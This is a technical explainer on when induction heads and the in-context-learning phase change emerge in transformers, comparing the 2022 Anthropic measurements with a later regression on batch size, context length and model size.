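# Timing of the induction-head phase change across transformer sizes

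## Induction heads, the loss bump and gradient flow

An induction head is a component that forms inside transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. When a name or phrase repeats in a text, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described such heads in two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. They reported that induction heads form abruptly and early, in roughly the same stretch of training whether a model has 13 million or 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They named this stretch the phase change. Theorists have since built simplified attention models whose training they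 can work out mathematically, and some of these models predict when induction heads should form.

### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token there. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The length of the vectors is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

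Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, so no position receives information from later text. It then converts the matches into attention weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current position's vector. Standard transformers also have multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position separately and which the induction circuit doesn't need.

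The model is trained to predict existing text one token at a time. The loss on each prediction, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 1/50 gives 3.9.

### The induction circuit

If each word is one token, the text "Helen Pickard left early because Helen" fills positions 1 to 6, and a good guess for position 7 is "Pickard". Two heads in different layers produce that guess as follows.

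1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends, from every position, to the position just before. At position 2 it adds a coded copy of "Helen" to the vector. That vector now contains both the token at position 2, "Pickard", and the token before it.
2. The induction head in the second layer computes its query at position 6 from the current token, "Helen". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head added, so the key at each position encodes the preceding token. Only position 2 has a key that matches "Helen", and nearly all the attention weight goes there.
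3. The value at position 2 encodes the token "Pickard" itself. The induction head adds it to the vector at position 6 in a form that raises the probability of "Pickard" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. A single standard head cannot do this. Olsson and colleagues point out that in a first-layer head, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, so the score between positions 6 and 2 depends only on "Helen" and "Pickard". The head can learn from training text that these two names go together, but it would then attend to "Pickard" just as strongly in a sentence where "Pickard" had followed some other word. Attending instead to position 1, where the first "Helen" stands, would not help, because the vector there contains no information about position 2.

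One-layer models learn a cruder substitute for induction heads. Elhage and colleagues found that attention heads in these models copy earlier tokens to places where those tokens are statistically plausible continuations, using associations fixed in the weights. This causes characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

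The two-layer requirement has exceptions, one of which also tests the explanation. Olsson and colleagues made a head's key at each position a trainable mixture of the key there and the key one position earlier. With these "smeared keys", a single head can perform induction on its own, and one-layer models went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different wiring that still needs two layers, in which the earlier head copies the position of the first "Helen" to the second one and the induction head attends one place further on. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a theoretical exception from Sanford and colleagues, in which one layer can suffice if the model is exponentially wider.

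The three-step account describes the previous-token head almost exactly, but the induction head does more than the account's simple rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the evidence in a comment published with the 2022 paper. His group took two-layer models without perceptrons and overwrote the attention weights of single heads with idealized ones. Forcing the previous-token head to attend to exactly the previous position preserved 99% of that head's contribution to lowering the loss. The idealized induction rule preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution. Letting the rule also match two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%.

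Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the same structure in the weight matrices of a two-layer attention-only model. They trained the model on lists of items and labels, where it has to give the label of one item from the list. In a simplified version of the model, three numbers are enough to describe the circuit: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the queried item attends to the matching label, and how strongly that label contributes to the output. These correspond to the three steps above, and they make the training of the circuit simple enough to analyse.

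### The loss bump and the two scores

Training loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. During the phase change it briefly steepens again, leaving a kink in the curve called the loss bump. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where the curve bends this way, and no bump at all in one-layer models. Since the curve averages over thousands of tokens, a visible change must affect many predictions, and ordinary text does contain a lot of repetition. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, their models became much better during the phase change at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

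In the 2022 paper, in-context learning means using earlier text to predict later text better. Other researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a context minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. A model with a loss of 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th has a score of −0.4, about the value that Olsson and colleagues measured after the phase change. This score means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues call the choice of the two positions somewhat arbitrary, though a text's language and type are usually clear by the 50th token.

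Because the score is a difference between two losses, it doesn't change when both fall by the same amount. If the same model later improves to 2.6 nats at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th, its predictions are much better but its score is still −0.4. The score also doesn't identify which mechanism uses the context.

For the heads themselves a separate measure is necessary. Tracing the weights is hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens that repeat. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the probability of that token. The prefix-matching score measures the first of these two properties. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, the model receives a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row, and the score of a head is

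score = (1/n) × the sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of a(i, i − n + 1),

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. With n = 4 the input might be K R T M K R T M. At position 5, the second K, the right place to attend is position 2, the R that followed the first K. For positions 6, 7 and 8 the right places are 3, 4 and 5. If the head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on them, its score is 0.75. Aoyama and colleagues normally set n to 50, and at that length a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. Random tokens matter here because a head cannot succeed on them through ordinary word statistics.

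Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times, so the two methods may score the same head differently. A high score also doesn't show that the head copies, which the definition also requires. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they attended to. To date the start of the phase change, Aoyama and colleagues fit connected straight segments to the score curve and take the point where the first two meet as the emergence point.

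### Updates, tokens and gradient-flow time

Training proceeds in updates, also called optimizer steps. In each update, the training program draws a batch of B sequences, each C tokens long, computes their average loss and shifts every parameter slightly to lower it. C is the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model processes at once. After U updates, the model has processed U × B × C training tokens.

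The larger models in the 2022 study had a context length of 8,192 tokens and had trained on 2.15 billion tokens after 2,048 updates, which is about a million tokens, or 128 sequences, per update. Aoyama and colleagues trained some of their models on 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, or 16,384 tokens. At that rate, 2.15 billion tokens would take 131,072 updates, 64 times as many. The same change can therefore happen after a similar number of tokens in two runs but after very different numbers of updates, or the other way round.

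Theory mostly uses a third clock. The gradient of the loss L is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Plain gradient descent changes a parameter θ at each update by

θ ← θ − η × dL/dθ,

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. As the steps shrink and their number grows, the jagged path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve that obeys

dθ/dt = −dL/dθ.

This idealization is called gradient flow. Each update advances time by the learning rate η, so gradient-flow time is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. A thousand updates at a learning rate of 0.01 and ten thousand updates at 0.001 both amount to 10 units of time.

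Neither batch size B nor context length C appears in gradient-flow time. Muşat and colleagues analyze gradient flow on the population loss, the average over every sequence the data could contain, which removes the randomness of sampling. In such a model, batch size has no effect, and context length can matter only by changing the loss. In real training, batches are noisy, and the learning rate usually rises from near zero, so early updates contribute little time. Most language models also train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the summed learning rate no longer converts cleanly into gradient-flow time.

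### A plateau in its simplest form

Gradient flow is smooth, yet it can produce curves that look flat for a long time and then rise sharply. A simple example is a quantity x that grows in proportion to its own size, dx/dt = x, from a starting value of 0.01. Then x = 0.01 × e^t, which reaches 1 when t = ln 100, about 4.6.

| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

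Halfway through, at t = 2.3, x has only reached 0.1. It covers the second half of the distance, from 0.5 to 1, in the last 0.7 units of time. The equation is the gradient flow of the loss L = −x²/2, which looks even flatter early on. At t = 2.3, the loss has fallen by only 1% of the amount it will have fallen when x reaches 1. Progress is slow during this stretch, called a plateau, because the slope of the loss is proportional to x, and x is tiny.

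The length of the wait depends on the growth rate and the starting value. If x grows at a rate r, so that dx/dt = r × x, it takes ln(1/x₀)/r units of time to grow from x₀ to 1. Doubling the rate halves the wait. Lowering the starting value from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 2.3 units when r = 1, because the wait depends on the logarithm of x₀. The apparent jump also depends on how x is plotted, since growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis.

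The induction circuit is more complicated than x, since its parts are of little use without one another and each part's growth depends on the others. But its timing still depends on a starting size and a growth rate, and a theorist can study how each changes with the model and the data. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, for example, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Such a theory is useful for real language models if it predicts when in training the phase change comes, how that time changes with model size, and how abrupt the change is.

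## What the 2022 measurements show, and how precisely

The evidence that induction heads form at about the same point in training at every size comes from 34 transformers, each trained once. Olsson and colleagues measured the small models frequently during training but the large ones only at widely spaced points. The small models therefore show the phase change in some detail, but over a narrow range of sizes. The large models span a thousandfold range of sizes, but their measurements locate the change only to within about a factor of two.

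### The models and the snapshots

The 12 small models have one to six layers, a width of 768, and 12 heads per layer. Six have only attention layers and the other six also have multilayer perceptrons, so only the depth varies within each group. Each model trained for 10,000 updates, about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot of its parameters every 50 updates, which gives 200 snapshots per model, roughly 50 million tokens apart.

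The six full-scale models belong to a family that Anthropic uses for several projects.

| Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 8 | 13 million |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 42 million |
| 10 | 1,280 | 20 | 200 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 32 | 810 million |
| 24 | 3,072 | 48 | 2.7 billion |
| 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 13 billion |

Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the same family in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The width is always 128 times the number of layers, which gives a parameter count of

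N = 12 × layers × width² ≈ 197,000 × layers³.

Depth and width both grow tenfold from the 4-layer model to the 40-layer model, and the parameter count grows a thousandfold. Because depth and width always grow together, comparing these models cannot separate their effects.

Snapshots of the full-scale models exist at update 32 and at every doubling up to 131,072, plus one or two from the end of training. Each model has 15, except the largest, which has 14. Around the phase change, the snapshots fall at 1.07, 2.15, 4.29 and 8.59 billion tokens, at least for the four smaller models.

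Of the remaining 16 of the 34 models, twelve have the same small architectures but trained only on internet books. The other four belong to the smeared-key experiment, which has two modified models and an ordinary counterpart for each. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and no model saw an example twice.

At each snapshot, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on the same 10,000 text excerpts of 512 tokens each, averaged the loss at every position, and calculated the in-context learning score from these averages. They also scored each head for prefix matching. In the small models, they switched off one head at a time to see what the model lost without it. They didn't do this in the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

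### What changes, and by how much

In-context learning jumps in every model with at least two layers. Before the jump, the loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap is about 0.4 nats, and it stays there until the end of training. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change. If the final gap is 0.4 nats, this implies that the gap before the jump was below 0.1 nats.

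The level after the jump is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, which surprised Olsson and colleagues, who had expected larger models to learn more from context. To check whether this result depended on their choice of positions, they measured the gap in loss between the last token of an 8,192-token context and various earlier positions, and again found only small differences between models. Around the 100th token, small models gained slightly more per token than large ones. The large models are better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a context, after which all models improve by about the same amount.

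The close match between these amounts is still unexplained. A further 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model to gain, because its loss at the 50th token is already lower. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models' greater ability might offset this difficulty, but they call it a mystery that the two should balance so exactly. They also warn that a constant score doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stays constant. Other circuits may take over part of the work later in training.

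The constant score describes the height of the jump and is not evidence about its timing. But it makes the timing easier to compare, because a single threshold, say a gap of 0.25 nats, would date the change in every model. Olsson and colleagues don't publish such dates. They mark the phase change on each plot as a band, which they choose from the slope of the in-context learning score, and the captions don't give a cut-off.

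The induction heads appear inside the same band. In the small models, the snapshots are close enough together to make this informative, and experiments with single heads add causal evidence. Turning off the induction heads in small attention-only models removes almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For the full-scale models, the only evidence is that the events coincide, which Olsson and colleagues note means less with 15 snapshots. Two unrelated events placed at random in the 14 gaps between snapshots would land in the same gap one time in 14.

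One-layer models don't go through the phase change and never develop much in-context learning. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from the one-layer model's at the bump.

Olsson and colleagues found two further signs of the change that don't rely on the 50th and 500th tokens. First, they recorded each snapshot's losses on 10,000 individual tokens and reduced them to the two directions in which the models varied most. When each model's training is plotted as a path along these directions, the path of every model with more than one layer turns sharply during the phase change. Second, they measured the slopes of the loss curves against the logarithm of training tokens. The ranking of small and large models by how fast their loss is falling reverses at the phase change. Olsson and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction, writing that the loss of small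 models falls more slowly before the change and faster after it, but also that small models unsurprisingly learn faster early in training. The ranking reverses on either description, but the point where slopes cross is hard to locate precisely.

### Two different windows

Olsson and colleagues give two different ranges for when the phase change happens. In the main text, they say in-context learning develops between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the model details, they place the phase change in the small models at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens. The plain text of the web version reads "13 billion" instead of "1–3 billion" because the dash is missing. The PDF has the dash, and 13 billion would be impossible because these models trained for only 10 billion tokens.

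The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens. The later one doesn't seem to be the window for large models, because the main text discusses the one-layer model alongside the others, and only the small models include a one-layer model. Its boundaries of 2.5 and 5 billion also don't match any snapshot of the full-scale models. The paper doesn't reconcile the two ranges. Aoyama and colleagues later quoted 1 to 3 billion.

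The measured starting time of induction-head formation is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2.5, even before considering model size. A single range also combines how long the change lasts in one model with how much its start differs between models. The small models with perceptrons have about 7 million parameters per layer, so their size triples from 14 million at two layers to 42 million at six. If the change started at 1 billion tokens in the smallest of these and 2 billion in the largest, both could still fit inside a window of 1 to 3 billion, yet the starting time would be growing roughly as the 0.6th power of size. With 200 snapshots per model, a drift that large would be obvious in the plots, and Olsson and colleagues report none. But they give no starting times for individual models, so readers cannot calculate precisely how closely those times agree.

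### How constant the timing is across a thousandfold range of size

The full-scale models allow a rough calculation. Suppose the time of the phase change, in training tokens, follows a power law,

time ∝ size^θ.

If θ = 0, the time doesn't depend on size, and if θ = 1, a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens. The largest full-scale model is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, so the time changes by a factor of 1,000^θ between them.

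If the change falls between the same two snapshots in both models, the two times differ by less than a factor of 2, and

|θ| < ln 2 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.10.

If the phase change falls one snapshot interval earlier or later in one of the models, the times can differ by up to a factor of 4, and the limit rises to about 0.20. Both numbers follow from the spacing of Olsson and colleagues' snapshots and the sizes of their models, but they did not fit such a law or state such a limit themselves.

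An exponent of 0.1 means 26% more tokens for every tenfold increase in size, and 0.2 means 58% more. Dependence that weak would not be visible in these data, but much stronger dependence would be. If the time grew with the square root of size, the phase change in the largest model would come after 32 times as many tokens as in the smallest, five snapshots later. So the measurements rule out a large effect of size, and "constant" means constant to within a factor of two to four over a thousandfold range of sizes.

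The same limit constrains only the combined effect of width and depth. Suppose the time of the phase change grows as width^a × depth^b. Width and depth both grow tenfold across the family, so the time changes by a factor of 10^(a+b), and a + b must lie between about −0.3 and 0.3, or between −0.6 and 0.6 if the phase change may fall one gap apart. A time proportional to width fits only if greater depth brings the phase change forward by nearly as much.

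The two largest models complicate the comparison. Up to update 2,048, or 2.15 billion tokens, all six models process the same number of tokens per update. After that, Olsson and colleagues report, changes to the training schedule raise the number for the 24- and 40-layer models. They don't say by how much. If it doubled at once, the next snapshot of these models would fall at 6.4 billion tokens, where the other four have theirs at 4.3 billion. The gap between snapshots would then be a factor of 3, and the limit on θ about 0.16. The switch also comes just before the main text's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens begins, so it affects the very stretch of training that matters. Without these two models, the comparison is clean but covers only a 64-fold range:

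| Models compared | Range of size | Limit on θ if the change falls in the same gap | Limit on θ if it falls one gap apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 40 layers (equal tokens per update assumed) | 1,000-fold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 to 16 layers | 64-fold | 0.17 | 0.33 |

These limits don't account for chance differences between runs. Training the same model again from different random starting values might shift the phase change, and one run per model can't show by how much. Olsson and colleagues also list several oddities, including an unexplained spike in the loss of the small six-layer model with perceptrons and an unusual head, not an induction head, that the six-layer attention-only model develops late in training. A second run would show whether these belong to the architecture or to one particular run. The two replications published with the paper did not date the formation of induction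 heads. Adam Scherlis found that the heads appear reliably in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum found candidates in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

### Conditions that all the runs share

Holding everything but size fixed is good experimental practice, and it is why the comparison between sizes means anything. But it also means that the agreement in timing might depend on the conditions the models share. Four of them could plausibly set the time:

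- The number of tokens per update was about 2^20, or roughly a million, in the small models throughout and in all full-scale models up to update 2,048.
- Every model had a context length of 8,192 tokens, which is long enough for a great many repetitions.
- The data came in the same order for all models on a given dataset. If some early stretch of it happened to be rich in repeated text, it would have reached every model at the same moment.
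- The learning rate rose from a low value over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This rise is the warm-up. Olsson and colleagues describe it for the small models. For the full-scale models, they mention only the later increase in tokens per update.

When the 2022 study trained its small models on internet books alone, the phase change developed in the same way, so it doesn't depend on a particular passage in the original data mixture. The study didn't run this check on models with more than six layers. All 34 models trained with the same context length, and the batch size changed only in the 24- and 40-layer models, after update 2,048. Aoyama and colleagues later varied context length and batch size deliberately, and the time of the phase change shifted with each.

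Olsson and colleagues say in the main text that the window doesn't appear to correspond to any scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). Whether this holds depends on which of their two windows one uses.

If the phase change runs from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the reply works. The warm-up ends a billion tokens before the phase change begins, and weight decay drops at update 4,750, just short of 5 billion tokens, which is too late to have triggered it. If the phase change runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, weight decay drops well after it ends, but the phase change begins while the learning rate is still rising. If the rise was linear, the rate at 1 billion tokens was two thirds of its peak. In the model details, Olsson and colleagues name the warm-up as the one scheduled change within the range of the phase change, which doesn't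 fit with their main text.

The warm-up is not enough by itself to cause the phase change, since the one-layer models had the same warm-up and never went through the change. It also doesn't determine the exact timing, because two-layer models with smeared keys changed earlier than ordinary ones on the same schedule. The cut in weight decay did have a purely scheduled effect, a slight kink in the loss curves of all the small models at exactly the same update.

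A weaker influence of the warm-up is harder to exclude. Models change slowly while the learning rate is low, so the warm-up may delay all of them and make their timing look more similar. Under plain gradient descent with a linear warm-up, the summed learning rate grows with the square of the number of tokens. A model that needs twice as much gradient-flow time as another would then need only 1.4 times as many tokens, provided both change before the warm-up ends. A factor of 2 in tokens could therefore correspond to a factor of 4 in gradient-flow time, and the limit of 0.10 on θ would become 0.20. These figures are only a guide, because the shape of the warm-up is an assumption and Adam would change the calculation. Repeating a few of the small models with a warm-up half or twice as long would test this influence directly, but none of the 34 runs does that.

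The small models all trained on the same number of tokens per update, so 1 billion tokens always took about 950 updates. A phase change that comes at the same number of tokens in all of them therefore also comes at the same number of updates, and the data cannot show which of the two matters. Tokens per update changed only in the 24- and 40-layer models, after update 2,048, and their snapshots are too far apart to tell whether the phase change followed tokens or updates.

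## Counting training in updates, tokens or gradient-flow time

Whether two models form induction heads at the same time depends on how one measures training. The small models of 2022 all processed the same number of tokens per update, so comparing them can't show whether timing depends on tokens or updates. Distinguishing the two requires models that differ in batch size or context length and in little else. Aoyama and colleagues trained such a set and found that induction heads emerge neither after a fixed number of tokens nor after a fixed number of updates.

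### What each clock predicts

Take a model that trains with batch size B and context length C and starts its phase change after U updates. Suppose that the change comes after a fixed amount of gradient-flow time, t*. At a constant learning rate η, this means

U = t*/η.

Batch size doesn't appear in this formula, since gradient flow on the population loss has no batch noise for a larger batch to reduce.

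Now suppose that the change comes after a fixed number of training tokens, N*. Then

U = N*/(B × C),

and doubling the batch halves the number of updates.

Both formulas have the form U ∝ B^β, with β = 0 for gradient flow and β = −1 for tokens. For example, a model trained with 16 sequences per update might change after 3,200 updates. With 512 sequences per update, 32 times as many, it should still change after 3,200 updates if the change occurs at a fixed gradient-flow time, but after 100 if it occurs at a fixed token count.

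Context length is a weaker test because gradient flow gives no general prediction for it, while token counting also gives it an exponent of −1. A longer context contains more repetitions to learn from but also more positions the induction head could attend to, so t* could increase or decrease.

The batch test works only at a fixed learning rate. Developers commonly raise the learning rate η in proportion to the batch size B, and gradient flow then gives U = t*/η ∝ 1/B. Token counting gives the same exponent, so the test can no longer distinguish the two.

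Floating-point operations are another possible measure of training time, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) reject it in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, an earlier and shorter version of the Georgetown work. Larger models use more operations per token, yet the 2022 models went through the phase change after about the same number of tokens, although their sizes differed by orders of magnitude. They must therefore have changed after very different amounts of compute. The 2022 timing is only accurate to a factor of two to four, but that uncertainty is small compared with the thousandfold range in operations per token.

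### How warm-up changes the conversion

Learning rates are rarely constant, so updates don't convert to gradient-flow time at a fixed rate. Let the learning rate rise linearly from zero to η over the first W updates and stay there. The time after U updates is the area under this schedule:

t = η × U²/(2W) during the warm-up,

t = η × (U − W/2) afterwards.

Write u* = t*/η for the number of updates the model would need at the full learning rate. Solving for U gives

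U = √(2 × W × u*) if u* is at most W/2,

U = u* + W/2 otherwise.

With a linear warm-up of 1,000 updates, a model that needs the equivalent of 200 full-rate updates to reach the phase change gets there after 632 updates, and a model that needs the equivalent of 800 gets there after 1,300. The second model needs four times as much gradient-flow time but only about twice as many updates.

Warm-up can also produce a batch effect that has nothing to do with gradients. If W is a fixed number of updates, β stays at 0. But both Olsson and colleagues and Aoyama and colleagues set the warm-up in tokens, the first group at 1.5 billion and the second at 1% of a billion-token run, or 10 million. Then W = (warm-up tokens)/(B × C), and a model that changes during the warm-up does so after

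U = √(2 × warm-up tokens × u*/(B × C))

updates. For a given u*, this is an exponent of −1/2 on batch size and on context length. Someone who trained models only this way might conclude that the truth lies halfway between updates and tokens, when gradient-flow time was deciding all along. Under Adam the simple conversion fails altogether, since batch noise also changes the size of the steps.

### The Georgetown experiment

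Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text, each token seen once. The 50-million-parameter model has 2 layers with 8 heads each, the 125-million model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the 350-million model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. For all three sizes, the learning rate rose to 0.0005 during a short warm-up, then fell along a cosine curve. To reach larger sizes, they added six public Pythia models that come with early checkpoints, which the next section covers.

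| Models | Batch size B | Context length C | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 50 million parameters | 4 to 512 | 4 to 2,048 | 15 |
| GPT-2 style, 125 million | 16 to 256 | 32 to 2,048 | 7 |
| GPT-2 style, 350 million | 16 to 256 | 32 to 2,048 | 7 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 2,048 | 6 |

The runs didn't cover every combination of batch size and context length. For the smallest model, one set of runs varied the batch size with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, and another varied the context with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. In three of these runs, with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the model never developed induction heads, so the fit leaves those runs out.

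They saved 30 checkpoints in each of their own runs, two very early and the rest at every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. At each checkpoint they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted these scores with three segments (the flat start, the rise and the final level) and dated emergence by the first knot, where the rise begins. Other researchers have used the steepest part of the curve or the first crossing of a threshold, both of which would tend to give a later date.

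In the series with varying batch size, each increase in batch size made induction heads emerge after fewer updates but more tokens. Increasing context length had the same effects.

To turn this into a formula, Aoyama and colleagues regressed the logarithm of U on the logarithms of B and C across the 35 models. The result is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Multiplying both sides by B × C gives the number of training tokens at emergence:

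tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the phase change by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 31%.

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000, but Aoyama and colleagues give it as 750,000 in a February 2026 preprint. The larger number fits their first version, where the regression gave an intercept of 13.5 (e^13.5 is about 730,000) and exponents of −0.51 for batch and −0.56 for context, which they rounded to −0.5 each. Using 750,000 with the newer exponents would make every predicted phase change 31% later.

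### Neither clock fits the batch exponent

The 95% interval is −0.452 to −0.286 for the batch exponent and −0.760 to −0.471 for the context exponent. The batch interval is far from both 0 and −1, so if the fit is even approximately right, induction heads don't emerge at a fixed gradient-flow time or a fixed number of tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens at emergence. Both quantities contain B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million tokens across the models, so even a poor formula would correlate well. Their cross-validation is a harder test. They split the 35 models into five groups, fitted the formula to four and predicted the number of updates in the fifth. The predictions accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out group. Across the splits, the batch exponent stayed between −0.35 and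 −0.40, and the context exponent between −0.54 and −0.65.

They also repeated six configurations of the smallest model with two more random seeds, for three runs each. The table gives the average over the three seeds, converted from the published logarithms, beside the 35-model formula's value for the same settings.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence | Updates from the formula |
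|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 6,800 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 2,900 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 1,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,350 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 810 |

Differences between seeds are small, with a standard deviation of 2% to 16% of the number of updates, depending on the configuration. The 2022 study couldn't estimate this variation because it had only one run per model. However, the three seeds share the same checkpoints, with none between 100 and 200 million tokens. If the fitting method misplaces a knot in that gap, it will probably do so in much the same way for every seed.

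The rows with a context of 1,024 tokens test the effect of batch size most directly. When the batch grows from 16 to 512 sequences per update, gradient flow predicts that induction heads will still form after 3,200 updates, while token counting predicts 100. The models took 810. Gradient flow does especially badly here because it predicts that induction heads would not form at all during the batch-512 run, which lasts only about 1,900 updates.

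Accounting for the learning-rate schedule does not reconcile these results with gradient flow. The warm-up lasts 10 million tokens, and induction heads emerge at 21 million or later in all six configurations. The cosine decay matters more, because the run with the largest batch is over 40% finished when its induction heads appear. Assuming a linear warm-up and a cosine that falls to zero, the summed learning rate at emergence equals about 2,900 full-rate updates at batch 16, 920 at batch 128 and 700 at batch 512. Under gradient flow, these three numbers should be equal. The average batch-size exponent across the three is −0.41, compared with −0.40 before the correction.

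The table also shows that a single exponent is a simplification. The number of updates falls with an exponent of about −0.58 between batch sizes 16 and 128, but about −0.13 between 128 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues connect this flattening to the critical batch size described by McCandlish and colleagues (2018). When batches are small, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, so each extra sequence helps. Once the estimate is good enough, more sequences add almost nothing and the number of updates stops falling. On this account, the phase change comes after a roughly fixed number of tokens when batches are small and a roughly fixed number of updates when they are large.

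A simple curve that covers both the small-batch and large-batch limits is U = U₀ × (1 + B₀/B), where B₀ is the critical batch size and U₀ is the number of updates that even a perfect gradient would require. The measurements at batches 16 and 128 fix B₀ at about 63 sequences and U₀ at about 650 updates, for a context of 1,024 tokens. The curve then gives 730 updates at batch 512, compared with a measured value of 810. That is decent agreement given the scatter between seeds and the coarse checkpoints, but one check on a two-parameter curve is weak evidence. The final loss gives some independent support, because when Aoyama and colleagues compared models with different batch sizes after the same billion tokens, the loss was lowest at batch 64 and rose on either side. However, the critical-batch argument normally assumes that the learning rate is tuned separately for each batch size, and here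 it was the same throughout.

If this is right, −0.37 is an average slope over a particular range of batch sizes and would differ over another range. The estimates do vary this way. The six repeated configurations alone give a batch exponent of −0.47 (standard deviation 0.03 across seeds), which is outside the interval from the 35 models, and the first version of the study gave −0.51. All of these estimates are inconsistent with exponents of 0 and −1, but none should be extrapolated far.

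The effect of context length also weakens as contexts get longer. At batch 16 the exponent is −0.80 between contexts of 64 and 256 tokens, −0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and −0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048. Aoyama and colleagues warn that their formula may apply only before these gains run out, and that emergence might come later again with very long contexts.

### How much room the fit leaves for model size

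When Aoyama and colleagues add parameter count to the regression, the exponent on parameter count is −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063. Predictions for the held-out models explain 85% of the variance on average with or without it. They conclude that emergence is independent of model size and leave size out of their formula.

The estimated exponent is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, is 138 times the size of the smallest, with 50 million. It would therefore need 138^0.125 = 1.85 times as many updates as the smallest at the upper end of the interval, and 53% as many at the lower end. So the data are compatible with no effect of size and with nearly a factor of 2 in either direction. The snapshots of the 2022 models are compatible with a similar effect, an exponent of up to 0.10 or 0.20 depending on how one reads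 them. Because the two studies used different models, data and methods, their similar limits on the effect of size are better evidence together than either is alone.

The design makes the size exponent hard to estimate. All six Pythia models have a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, and no other model in the fit has that combination or processes as many tokens per update. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the largest batch in the study. The Pythia models also have their own training recipe and are trained on data that is more repetitive than the web text. If any of these differences shifts all the Pythia models together, the regression will spread the shift over the exponents for batch, context and size, with no way to determine which of them it belongs to. The regression can cleanly estimate only the trend within Pythia and the trend from 50 to 350 million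 parameters within the GPT-2-style models.

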